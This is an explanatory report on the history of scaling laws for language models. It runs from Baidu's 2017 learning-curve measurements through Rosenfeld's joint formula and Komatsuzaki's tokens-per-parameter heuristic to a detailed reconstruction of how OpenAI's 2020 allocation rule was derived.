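# Scaling laws for language models from Baidu's 2017 measurements to the Chinchilla correction of 2022

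## What a scaling law measures, and when the main studies appeared

A scaling law for language models is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates how well a model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used to train it. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, traces the modern study of these laws to experiments in 2017 at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Developers value the laws because a very large model costs too much to train several times. Instead, they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to their full budget.

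Two of these laws gave conflicting advice about how to spend a computing budget. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that most of any increase should go into a bigger model, with only modest growth in the training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model and text should grow at about the same rate. The OpenAI rule ("the 2020 law") led developers to build models too large for their budgets and train them on too little text. The DeepMind rule ("the 2022 law") corrected it 26 months later. This report examines how much of that time went to waiting for machines and how much to an analysis that nobody had done.

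### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly word fragments. Kaplan and colleagues counted 1.4 tokens per word in the web text OpenAI used for its 2020 experiments. D stands for the number of tokens a model processes during training.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Researchers disagree about whether to count those in the embedding tables, which turn each token and its position into a vector. Kaplan and colleagues left them out. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the report on OpenAI's GPT-3, included them in its figure of 175 billion. The choice hardly changes N for GPT-3, where the tables hold less than half a percent of the parameters, but it changes N greatly for a very small model. One model in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 experiments, with two layers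 and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters in the body of the network and 6.6 million in the tables.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text and measured in nats. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2.4 nats, the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 9 percent.

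Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Passing one token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues list 3.14 × 10^23 because they use the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. This formula omits the attention operation, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. They estimate that attention usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total for the models they examined. For a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of a model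 halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

### Power laws and irreducible loss

A power law is a relation of the form y = k·x^a. Each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, and on a graph with two logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line whose slope is the exponent a. For models with ample text and long training, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N leaves out the embedding tables. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Going from 100 million parameters to a billion lowers it from 2.83 to 2.38 nats, a gain of 0.45, and the next tenfold increase would gain only 0.38. Progress along a power law is steady in percentage terms and ever more expensive in absolute ones.

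A pure power law also heads towards zero, which a real loss cannot reach. Many different words can sensibly follow "she opened the", and no model can know which one the writer chose. The loss that would remain with unlimited model size and unlimited data is the irreducible loss, E. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, built such a floor into a joint formula for model size and data size, and Hoffmann and colleagues later used a close relative of it:

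L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because its training text is finite. Kaplan and colleagues had no E in their equations. They knew that the curves must eventually flatten, because natural language has some entropy (unpredictability), but they saw no flattening in the range they measured. Their exponents are hard to compare with exponents fitted with E, because the two describe different curves even where both curves fit the same points well.

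### What the allocation exponent decides

For any fixed compute budget, there is a best model size. A model that is too small stops improving with more text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has been trained on enough. The split between model size (N) and training data (D) that gives the lowest loss is called *compute-optimal*. The term considers only training compute, not the compute that a smaller model saves when it is used afterwards.

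Both laws describe how the best split between model size and training text changes as the compute budget grows. In each, the best model size follows a power law in compute, N_opt ∝ C^a, where a is the allocation exponent. Since C ≈ 6ND, the best amount of text follows D_opt ∝ C^(1−a). The exponent is about 0.73 in the 2020 law and about 0.50 in the 2022 law.

| Increase in compute | Model growth, a = 0.73 | Text growth, a = 0.73 | Model and text growth, a = 0.50 |
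|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Published figures for the tenfold row differ slightly because of rounding. Kaplan and colleagues give 5 times the model size and 2 times the data, and Hoffmann and colleagues quote the same advice as 5.5 and 1.8 times.

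A difference between exponents that looks tolerable over one tenfold increase in compute compounds over several. With an exponent of 0.73, the number of tokens per parameter falls to about a third with each tenfold increase, and to one twenty-fourth after three. With an exponent of 0.50, it stays constant. The exponent determines how fast the ratio changes, but its starting level also depends on the constant in front of the power law. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test the 2022 law, was trained on 20.

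The exponent follows from the three-term formula. Replacing D with C/(6N) and finding the N that minimizes the loss gives a = β/(α + β). If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, α equals β and the budget growth divides evenly between parameters and text. If the data penalty shrinks faster than the model penalty, a little extra text helps a lot, and most of the new compute should go into parameters. The dispute over 0.73 and 0.50 is therefore about how quickly extra text stops helping, and an error in measuring the value of text will lead to an error in the exponent.

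### Why a training run takes time

Training is a sequence of updates. In each one, the machines process a batch of text, compute which change to each parameter would lower the loss, and adjust all the parameters slightly before starting the next batch. GPT-3's full-size batches held 3.2 million tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens would take about 94,000 successive updates at that size. The actual number was somewhat higher because Brown and colleagues started with small batches and enlarged them over the first few billion tokens.

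The size of each shift in the model's weights depends on the learning rate, which follows a schedule. The rate rises from a low value during warm-up, because large shifts can destabilise a model early in training, and then decays so that the model can settle. For GPT-3, the warm-up lasted 375 million tokens, and the decay to a tenth of the peak rate ran over 260 billion. The decay has to be set for a planned length of training. Partway through a long run the shifts are still large, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss at that point is higher than the final loss of a shorter run whose decay ended there.

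More chips can shorten a run by sharing a larger batch among them, up to a limit that McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described. A batch yields a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to move. Enlarging the batch averages the noise away, but once the estimate is good, further text in the same batch adds almost nothing. If S is the number of updates needed to reach a given loss and D the number of tokens processed on the way, then

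(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and D_min are the smallest values possible. The ratio D_min/S_min is the *critical batch size*. A run at that batch size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum text. With batches ten times larger, the updates fall from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, while the text rises from 2 to 11 times. That saves 45 percent of the updates for five and a half times the compute, and no quantity of hardware gets below S_min.

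The work inside each update is also sequential, because each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled both kinds of waiting and estimated that a three-month run could not exceed about 10^31 FLOP with the technology of the time. That is about thirty million times the compute of GPT-3, so the large runs of 2020 to 2022 were far below the limit. Their length probably depended far more on how many chips a laboratory could assemble and how large a batch it could use without waste. Clearer thinking can lead to better or fewer runs, but the 94,000 updates inside one must still happen in order.

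### The studies in order

The main publications appeared on these dates:

- December 2017: Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported from Baidu that error falls as a power law of dataset size in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition.
- September 2019: Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their joint formula for model size and data size, tested on image and language tasks.
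- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues published the 2020 law.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3.
- December 2021: DeepMind presented Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, in *Scaling Language Models* (2021).
- March 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues published the 2022 law together with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and used the same compute as Gopher.

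These are publication dates, and the work behind each entry began earlier. The public record therefore took 26 months to change, from January 2020 to March 2022, but DeepMind's researchers must have known their result sooner.

Correcting the 2020 law involved three tasks, each of which could have taken up part of the interval. One was noticing that the law might be wrong. This mostly takes reading and arithmetic to check whether the published equations agree with one another, and whether the experiments behind them treated small and large models, or short and long runs, alike. It requires little or no new model training.

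Estimating the right exponent requires new runs. A researcher has to vary N and D independently over a range of budgets and give each run a learning-rate schedule that suits its length. The runs can be small compared with GPT-3, but they must be numerous and cover a wide enough range to give a reliable slope. Good analysis can reduce the number needed.

Confirming the new exponent on a large model is the step that better thinking could speed up least. Small runs don't settle whether the fitted line holds at a hundred or a thousand times their scale, and a sceptical developer with one big budget to spend has reason to want a full-scale demonstration. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs of that size, Gopher and Chinchilla. Even so, not all of the wait was added delay, because laboratories were going to train large models in those years anyway, and one that trusted its small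 experiments could have used its next large model as the test.

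## Early measurements of error against dataset size, 2017 to 2019

The earliest studies of scaling measured how fast a model's error falls as its training set grows. They did not address how to split a computing budget. A graph of error against training-set size is called a *learning curve*, and researchers were extrapolating such curves decades before anyone trained a large language model.

### Learning curves before 2017

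In the early 1990s, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories described a way to predict a network's error without training it on all the data, in a paper called *Learning Curves*. They had 60,000 handwritten digits, and training a network on all of them took three weeks, so they could not try every design. They assumed that error falls along a power law towards a floor as the training set grows, and fitted that curve to results from three smaller training sets. The curve predicted that a new network, trained on all the digits, would have less than half the error of the existing one. When they trained the new network on the full set, the result agreed well with the prediction.

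Theorists of the period expected steep curves, and most of their results gave an exponent of −0.5 or −1. For example, the error in estimating a coin's bias from n flips shrinks in proportion to n^−0.5, so four times as many flips halve it. The digit experiments fitted the theory, but Cortes and colleagues also noticed that harder tasks had shallower curves, which no theory explained.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied how to choose the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Well-edited text already contains the correct answers, so they could train on up to a billion words at a time when researchers usually used a million or fewer. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, credits them with observing a power law between error and dataset size.

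### Baidu's method

By 2017 several teams had reported power laws for single applications. Hestness and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern held across deep learning, and they put each task through the same procedure:

1. Pick a network design with the best published results on a large dataset, and reproduce those results. Switch off regularization, meaning techniques such as weight decay that stop a model from memorizing its examples, so that the number of parameters reflects what the model can really hold.
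2. Shuffle the dataset and draw subsets from it, starting at around 0.1 percent and roughly doubling each time. Set aside one validation set, with no examples in common with any subset, and score every model on it.
3. On the smallest subset, train many models with different depths and widths, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss.
4. For the next subset, guess a larger model size from the previous winner and train a range of models around the guess. In most cases, vary the batch size and learning rate too. Keep the best model and repeat with the next subset.
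5. Plot the best error against subset size on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line. Do the same for the number of parameters in the winning models.

The data came from roughly 50 years of GPU time, and the longest training runs took six weeks.

Repeating the search for the best model on each subset of the data accounts for much of the computation, but the method needs it. When the Baidu team trained German-to-English translation models of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, the error levelled off once the models ran out of capacity. The curve through the best model for each subset kept falling for longer. The exponents were −0.36 and −0.30 for the fixed models, and −0.128 for the curve through the best models. Part of that difference arises because the fits for the fixed models include a constant for the plateau, so their exponents describe only the error above it.

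### Shallow curves in every domain

All four domains showed power laws, with exponents much closer to zero than theory predicted. The last column in this table is calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |
| Language modelling, characters | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
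| Machine translation | Share of tokens wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Share of images wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification | Loss | −0.350 | 7 times |
| Value common in theory | | −0.5 | 4 times |

The two rows for image classification come from the same task, so the exponent depends partly on the error measure. A more lenient score, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five, gave an exponent of −0.488. Hestness and colleagues left that exponent out of their quoted range of −0.35 to −0.07.

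They had no explanation for the shallow slopes. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), Rosenfeld's thesis, reports that later theoretical work explained the power law but not why the error levels off at the bottom.

A full learning curve has three regions, and the straight line covers only the middle one. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. In the image experiments, this lasted until the training set held about 25 pictures for each of the 1,000 categories. The power-law region comes next, where each new example helps the model improve. Finally, the curve flattens towards the irreducible error, which includes the effects of mislabelled examples and true unpredictability. The Baidu team saw this last region only in toy problems. As Villalobos points out, a plain power law models the middle region well but not the transitions on either side, so a line fitted there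 can't be used to predict where it will stop working.

The word-prediction experiments are the closest to later work on language models. Baidu used the Billion Word Dataset with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words, and trained on subsets from 0.1 to 40 percent of the text. The team compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. One was the LSTM, then a standard design, and the other was the recurrent highway network, which does several steps of processing for each word. Both gave an exponent close to −0.066. Deepening the LSTM from two layers to four made it about 1.5 percent less accurate but did not change the slope. In these tests, a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If that holds generally, researchers can save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and expect the same ranking on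 larger ones.

Once the subsets reached about 10 percent of the dataset, the word models began to do worse than the straight line predicted. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to poor tuning, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed a good part of the gap. Their explanation was reasonable, because tuning cannot push a model below the loss it is capable of reaching. But they tuned most where the results departed from the line, so they could easily have missed a slight real bend at the large end. Poor tuning at one end of the range can tilt the slope of any such fit.

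### How the best model grows with the data

The winning models grew more slowly than the datasets. For the two-layer LSTM and the recurrent highway network, the best number of parameters followed

N_best ∝ D^0.69

where D is the size of the training set. Turned around, this gives D ∝ N^1.45. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 10^1.45 ≈ 28 times the text before its size pays off fully. With the four-layer LSTM, whose exponent was 0.78, the figure is about 19 times, and for image classification, at 0.57, it is about 56. On each of these estimates the amount of data per parameter has to rise as models grow.

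In the related work section of their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI noted that their result contradicted Baidu's. Baidu had found that the data needed grows faster than model size N, whereas they found that it grows more slowly, as N^0.74, so a model ten times larger needs only 5.5 times the data. They did not explain the discrepancy there. The two teams had not measured quite the same thing, since Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset, while OpenAI looked for the dataset size that would keep a given model's overfitting small.

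Baidu's experiments could not determine the best model size for a fixed compute budget, because they did not measure error against compute. The team trained each model until it reached its best validation loss, so larger models on larger subsets used more compute. The best size for a fixed compute budget may differ from the best size for a fixed dataset, because a larger model risks memorizing its examples when data is scarce, but risks having its training end too early when compute is scarce.

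If one ignored this and assumed that every model makes the same number of passes over its data, compute would grow as N × N^1.45, and the allocation exponent would be 1/2.45, or about 0.41. This is not a measurement of the compute-optimal split, but it is below 0.50, while OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 is above it. Nothing in the Baidu curves suggested that model size should grow faster than dataset size.

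In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, three members of the team, extended the curves to accuracy targets that experts considered desirable and calculated the compute and hardware that training would need. For word prediction, the best result at the time was a loss of 3.37 nats per word, from models with about a billion parameters trained on 768 million words. The target was 2.48 nats. With an exponent of −0.066, reaching it would take (3.37/2.48)^(1/0.066), or about 100, times as much text. With the paper's exponent of 0.68 for model size, it would also take about 23 times as many parameters. That comes to 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters, including the embedding tables, and raises the number of words per parameter from about 0.7 to 3.2.

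*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) estimated that one pass over the text needed to reach its language-modeling target would take a single accelerator chip about 84 years. With 2,048 chips and a network design that needed less computation, the estimate fell to about a week. Across all the tasks studied, reaching the accuracy targets would require 33 to 971 times more data and models 6.6 to 456 times larger.

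The word-prediction estimate is probably optimistic because it extends the straight line all the way to the target of 2.48 nats. That target was close to an estimate of the entropy of English, where the curve should flatten. The paper also calculates the compute needed for a model and dataset already chosen, without considering whether a different combination could reach the same loss with less compute.

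### A joint formula for model and data

In September 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues set out to find a formula for error that included both model size and dataset size. They objected that Baidu's power law did not give the error of any particular model, and that finding the best models had required a compute-intensive search at large scale.

They built the formula from two observations. With the dataset fixed, enlarging the model lowers the error along a power law until it reaches a plateau whose height depends on the dataset. Enlarging the dataset with the model fixed has the same effect, except that the height of the plateau depends on the model. The sum E + A/N^α + B/D^β reproduces both patterns because, as either model size N or dataset size D grows very large, its term shrinks toward zero and leaves a plateau set by the other.

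For a tiny model the sum heads towards infinity, whereas a real model does no worse than guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put the sum inside a second function. They wrote it with a complex number, but it is equivalent to

error = ε₀ × e / √(e² + η²)

where e is the three-term sum, ε₀ is the error of random guessing and η sets the point at which learning takes hold. If e is much larger than η, the error stays at ε₀. If e is much smaller, the error is proportional to e. They chose this function for convenience and did not claim that it was the true one.

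To fit the constants, they trained models at 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each of nine datasets, six of images and three of text. The largest text experiment started with 100 million words of Wikipedia and a Transformer-XL, which is related to the networks behind GPT-3, with 41 million parameters outside the embedding tables. They repeatedly divided the model's size by four, down to 1/4,096 of the original, and the amount of text by two, down to 1/32. For each dataset, they then chose the constants that minimized the squared relative difference between predicted and measured error.

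On combinations of model and dataset size held out of the fitting, the predictions were off by less than 1 percent on average, with a standard deviation under 5 percent. In a harder test of extrapolation, a fit using only models up to 1/16 of full size and up to 1/8 of the data predicted the error of all larger combinations. The average deviation was 4.5 percent on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.5 percent on the Wikipedia text.

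DeepMind's 2022 formula is the same sum without the outer function. Hoffmann and colleagues presented it as a "classical risk decomposition", a standard way of dividing a model's error by its causes. D has a slightly different meaning in the two formulas. For Rosenfeld and colleagues, it was the size of a dataset that the model trained on many times, whereas DeepMind's models trained on fresh text throughout, so D also measured the length of training. The fitted exponents are not directly comparable, because the outer function still noticeably bends the fitted curve for Wikipedia at the largest sizes.

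In discussing possible uses of their 2019 results, Rosenfeld and colleagues derived a rule for allocating compute. They noted that training compute is proportional to model size times dataset size, N × D, if the number of passes over the data stays constant, and they minimized that product for a given error. The rule implies the same allocation exponent as the later DeepMind formula, β/(α + β), but they did not say how model size and dataset size should grow with the compute budget. Their appendix gives α as 0.56 and β as 0.74 for the Wikipedia text, so the allocation exponent is 0.57. Ten times the compute would then go into a model 3.7 times larger and 2.7 times the data.

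This would have been weak evidence against 0.73. The two smaller text collections, of two million words or fewer, give 0.70 and 0.82, so the three results fall on both sides of OpenAI's value, and none is as low as 0.50. Rosenfeld and colleagues also kept the learning rate and all other training settings the same at every size, which they acknowledged as a restriction. The paper did provide a method that someone with larger models and better-tuned runs could have applied at once. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI said that the paper had appeared after they completed their work and made similar predictions about how loss depends on model and data.

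### Komatsuzaki's five tokens per parameter

Three months before the joint formula appeared, Komatsuzaki (2019) addressed the budget question directly in *One Epoch Is All You Need*. Models at the time were often trained on the same text repeatedly. Each full pass is an epoch, and the paper lists 40 epochs for BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and 20 or perhaps 100 for OpenAI's GPT-2. Komatsuzaki recommended collecting enough text to use each piece only once. In a test with a 45-million-parameter Transformer, a run on fresh text matched the best loss of a ten-epoch run after less than a third as many updates.

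Komatsuzaki next compared models at equal compute, trading model size against the length of training. He trained Transformers with 18, 45 and 128 million parameters, including the embedding tables, and replotted their loss curves against compute. The 45-million model overtook the smallest after 12,000 of its own updates and fell behind the largest after 84,000. Each model had the lowest loss of the three over some range of tokens per parameter, where tokens were whole words, and these ranges overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5. The geometric mean of those limits is about 4.5, which Komatsuzaki rounded to 5.

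Komatsuzaki pointed out that if the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant, the best model size rises linearly with the number of updates, and compute rises with the square of model size. The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power 0.50, the same exponent as in the 2022 Chinchilla law, though Komatsuzaki's ratio was 5 tokens per parameter rather than 20.

However, Komatsuzaki assumed the constant ratio without testing it. The paper's only evidence about how model size should scale with compute is the pair of crossing points. Between them, compute rises sevenfold and the midpoint between the two competing model sizes rises 2.7 times, which gives an exponent of 0.50. Without the embedding tables, the dimensions of the three networks imply roughly 5, 19 and 75 million parameters. The midpoint then rises fourfold, and the exponent from the same runs becomes 0.71. Two points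 are far too few to establish the exponent, but they show that the choice of which parameters to count can move it nearly all the way from the 2022 law's value to the 2020 law's.

The losses also came from points partway along training curves rather than from separate runs planned to end at those points. Any effect of the learning-rate schedule on these losses would also affect the ratio.

Komatsuzaki's heuristic would have led developers in 2019 to train larger models with fewer passes over the data. By Komatsuzaki's estimate, GPT-2 had processed at least 106 tokens per parameter and BERT 340, nearly all of them repeats. OpenAI gave similar advice a few months later, and Kaplan and colleagues noted "some parallels" between their findings on compute and Komatsuzaki's. Moving compute into parameters was sensible compared with the practice of the day. The two rules diverge only as the compute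 budget keeps growing, because Komatsuzaki's holds the ratio at 5 tokens per parameter while OpenAI's lets it fall without limit.

Komatsuzaki ran these experiments on a single V100, a data-centre GPU of the time, so a university researcher in 2019 could study the trade-off between model size and amount of text. It was less certain that the results would hold for a model a thousand times larger, and Komatsuzaki ended the paper by hoping that others would check them at larger scale.

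## OpenAI's 2020 experiments and the advice to favour larger models

On 23 January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a study in which the largest model was two million times the size of the smallest, compared with seven times in Komatsuzaki's. They fitted equations relating the loss to model size, data and length of training, and used them to work out how to divide a compute budget. They advised developers to favour larger models, writing that "big models may be more important than big data", and to stop training well before the loss levels off.

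### The training runs

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages. OpenAI gathered the pages from links posted on Reddit, keeping only links with a score of at least three from other users' votes. The researchers set aside 0.66 billion of the collection's 23 billion tokens for measuring the loss. For experiments on scarce data, they cut the training text in stages to about 22 million tokens.

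Model size N ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding tables. In a Transformer of standard proportions, N is about 12 × layers × width², so the 768-parameter model had a single layer of width 8. Several models had roughly 1.5 billion parameters but very different shapes, from 6 wide layers to 207 narrow ones.

At a fixed N, changing the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. A model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers, the shape of GPT-2. The team could therefore describe a model's size by N alone.

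By default, a run lasted 250,000 updates with a batch of 524,288 tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the training text. The learning rate rose linearly for the first 3,000 updates (1.6 billion tokens), then followed a cosine curve down to zero at the last update. Most runs used Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into updates. For models above a billion parameters, the team ran short of memory and used Adafactor, which needs less.

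Kaplan and colleagues recorded the loss throughout each training run. To find the best model for a compute budget C, they calculated how many updates each model could make within C, looked up its loss at that update and picked the model with the lowest loss. One run per model was therefore enough to cover many budgets. The same learning-rate schedule, planned for 250,000 updates, applied to all of them.

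The team also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Baidu had used. They matched Transformers on words near the start of a passage but did worse on later words, where more of the earlier text can help with prediction. As the Transformers grew, their loss on books, Wikipedia and general web pages fell at almost the same rate as on WebText2, though it stayed higher by a nearly constant amount.

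### Equations for size, data and training time

The law for model size, whose exponent is 0.076, has a counterpart for dataset size. To measure it, Kaplan and colleagues took one large model with 36 layers and trained it on subsets of the text, stopping each run when the test loss no longer fell. They fitted

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

where D is the number of different tokens in the subset. Doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6 percent, against 5 percent for doubling the parameters.

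A further equation covers models that are short of both parameters and text:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

The fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. The equation reduces to a law in N alone when text is unlimited, and to a law in D alone when model size is unlimited. Inside the brackets D has an exponent of 1, because the team expected overfitting to shrink in proportion to 1/D on large datasets. They called this speculative and justified the equation mainly by how well it fit the data. The fit failed only for the smallest subset, where one pass through the text took 40 updates.

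The equation also gives the amount of text a model needs to avoid overfitting. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point end with losses about 0.02 nats apart. To keep the loss added by overfitting below that level, D must be at least 5,000 × N^0.74. For a billion parameters this is 23 billion tokens, about the size of WebText2.

Unlike the three-term sum used by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by DeepMind, this formula has an outer exponent that makes the benefit of more text depend on the size of the model. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta found that real losses show this dependence. They kept DeepMind's separate exponents and irreducible loss but raised the sum of the model and data terms to a power, as in the 2020 formula. This change cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. On a grid of 404 model and data combinations, the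 error in predicting the losses of larger models fell from 1.48 to 0.47 percent. These results support the form of the 2020 equation, though not its exponents.

However, L(N, D) says nothing about a limited compute budget, since it assumes that every model trains until its test loss stops falling. The allocation rule came from a different equation, in which the length of training takes the place of the dataset:

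L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76

S_min is the number of updates a run with a very large batch would need to reach the same loss. The equation adds a size term, which only a bigger model can reduce, to a training term, which shrinks as the run goes on. Kaplan and colleagues fitted it to every point of the training curves after warm-up. The fit was poor early in training and better later, but they considered it "quite compelling" for such a simple formula.

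For a model with 100 million parameters, the size term is 2.80 nats. The training term is 0.31 nats after 10,000 large-batch updates and 0.05 after 100,000, so training for ten times as long lowers the loss by 0.25 nats. Making the model ten times larger and stopping at 10,000 updates lowers it by 0.46. With the batch size unchanged, both options use ten times the compute. The larger model does better because the training term, with its exponent of 0.76, shrinks quickly and soon leaves little for further training to improve.

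### Correcting for a fixed batch size

Nearly all the runs used the same batch size, although no single batch size suits a whole run. McCandlish and colleagues had found that the critical batch size grows as the loss falls. Early in training, different samples of text lead to similar parameter updates, so a small batch is enough. Later, the signal that the samples share weakens relative to the noise, so larger batches are needed to detect it.

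Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for Transformers of two sizes by training them with many different batches. At the same loss, both models had the same critical batch size, so the fitted law contains no N:

B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8

The exponent is 1/0.21, and the result is in tokens. The law gives the compute that a run would have needed with a batch far below the critical size, where no text goes to waste:

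C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

Here C is the compute the run used and B is its batch size. The figures below follow from these two formulas with B set to the default of 524,288 tokens.

| Loss (nats) | Critical batch size (tokens) | C_min as a share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39,000 | 7% |
| 5 | 94,000 | 15% |
| 4 | 270,000 | 34% |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 67% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 million | 83% |

A run that stopped at 5 nats had wasted 85 percent of its compute because its batch was too large. The team could have avoided the correction by training at the critical batch size from the start, but that size depends on the loss a run is meant to reach, and they called it "a moving target".

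Later measurements cast some doubt on the batch-size law. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and the amount of text separately. With the amount of text fixed, a model eight times larger had a critical batch size only about 20 percent larger, even though a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same text. With model size fixed, the critical batch size roughly tripled when the text increased tenfold. *Power Lines* (2025) also reports that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens. The length of training is therefore a better guide to the critical batch size than the loss is, though within a run the loss usually falls as training continues.

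The minimum compute at very small batches is also an idealization. Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that the formula behind the correction implies that a batch size of one uses the least compute. In experiments with AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, the best batch size instead grows with the number of training tokens, and smaller batches give a worse loss. A real run with a tiny batch might therefore need more compute than C_min.

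*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, questions the assumptions needed to estimate the critical batch size from gradient noise. This criticism does not apply to the correction Kaplan and colleagues made, because they based it on direct measurements and used the gradient noise only for comparison.

### Deriving the allocation rule

The rule follows in four steps from L(N, S) and the batch-size law. Below, S stands for S_min and B for the critical batch size.

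1. Write compute in terms of the three quantities it pays for: C_min = 6 × N × B × S. With compute fixed, a larger model leaves fewer updates.
2. Find the best model size. If N rises by 1 percent, S must fall by 1 percent. The size term then falls by 0.077 percent and the training term rises by 0.76 percent. At the best N these changes cancel, so 0.077 × size term = 0.76 × training term. The training term is then about a tenth of the size term, which means that training should stop when the loss is about 10 percent above the level the model could eventually reach. (B depends on the loss, but at the minimum a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged.)
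3. Express everything in terms of the loss. Since the two terms keep the same proportion to each other, each is a fixed share of L. Inverting the power laws gives N ∝ L^−13.0, S ∝ L^−1.3 and B ∝ L^−4.8.
4. Multiply these together. Compute grows as L^−19.1, and each quantity's exponent is its share of that total: 13.0/19.1 = 0.68 for model size, 0.25 for batch size and 0.07 for the number of updates.

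To lower the loss by 10 percent, a developer needs a model 3.9 times larger, a batch 1.65 times larger and 1.15 times as many updates, which together take about 7.5 times as much compute. Most of the extra compute goes into the larger model because the loss falls so slowly as the model grows.

Kaplan and colleagues also obtained the exponents without the equation, by finding the best model for each value of C_min on the corrected training curves. This gave

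N ∝ C_min^0.73, B ∝ C_min^0.24, S ∝ C_min^0.03

and these are the exponents of the published rule. The amount of text is B × S, so it grows as C_min^0.27. The two methods agree fairly well, since 0.68 and 0.73 correspond to models 4.8 and 5.4 times larger for ten times the compute. But both used the same training runs, so their agreement could not reveal a fault in the runs themselves.

The exponent for updates was so small that the team thought it might be zero. If so, a larger compute budget would hardly lengthen training, because developers could process the extra text in larger batches spread over more chips, and the number of sequential updates would stay nearly the same. For a billion times more compute, the rule gives a model over a million times larger and a batch more than 100 times larger, with only about twice as many updates.

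Kaplan and colleagues calculated how much compute their rule would save compared with common practice, which they assumed was to train until the loss was within about 2 percent of its final level. By their equations, a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 percent less compute. In their training runs, larger models also reached any given loss after processing less text. A very large model needed almost 100 times less text than the smallest model that could reach the same loss.

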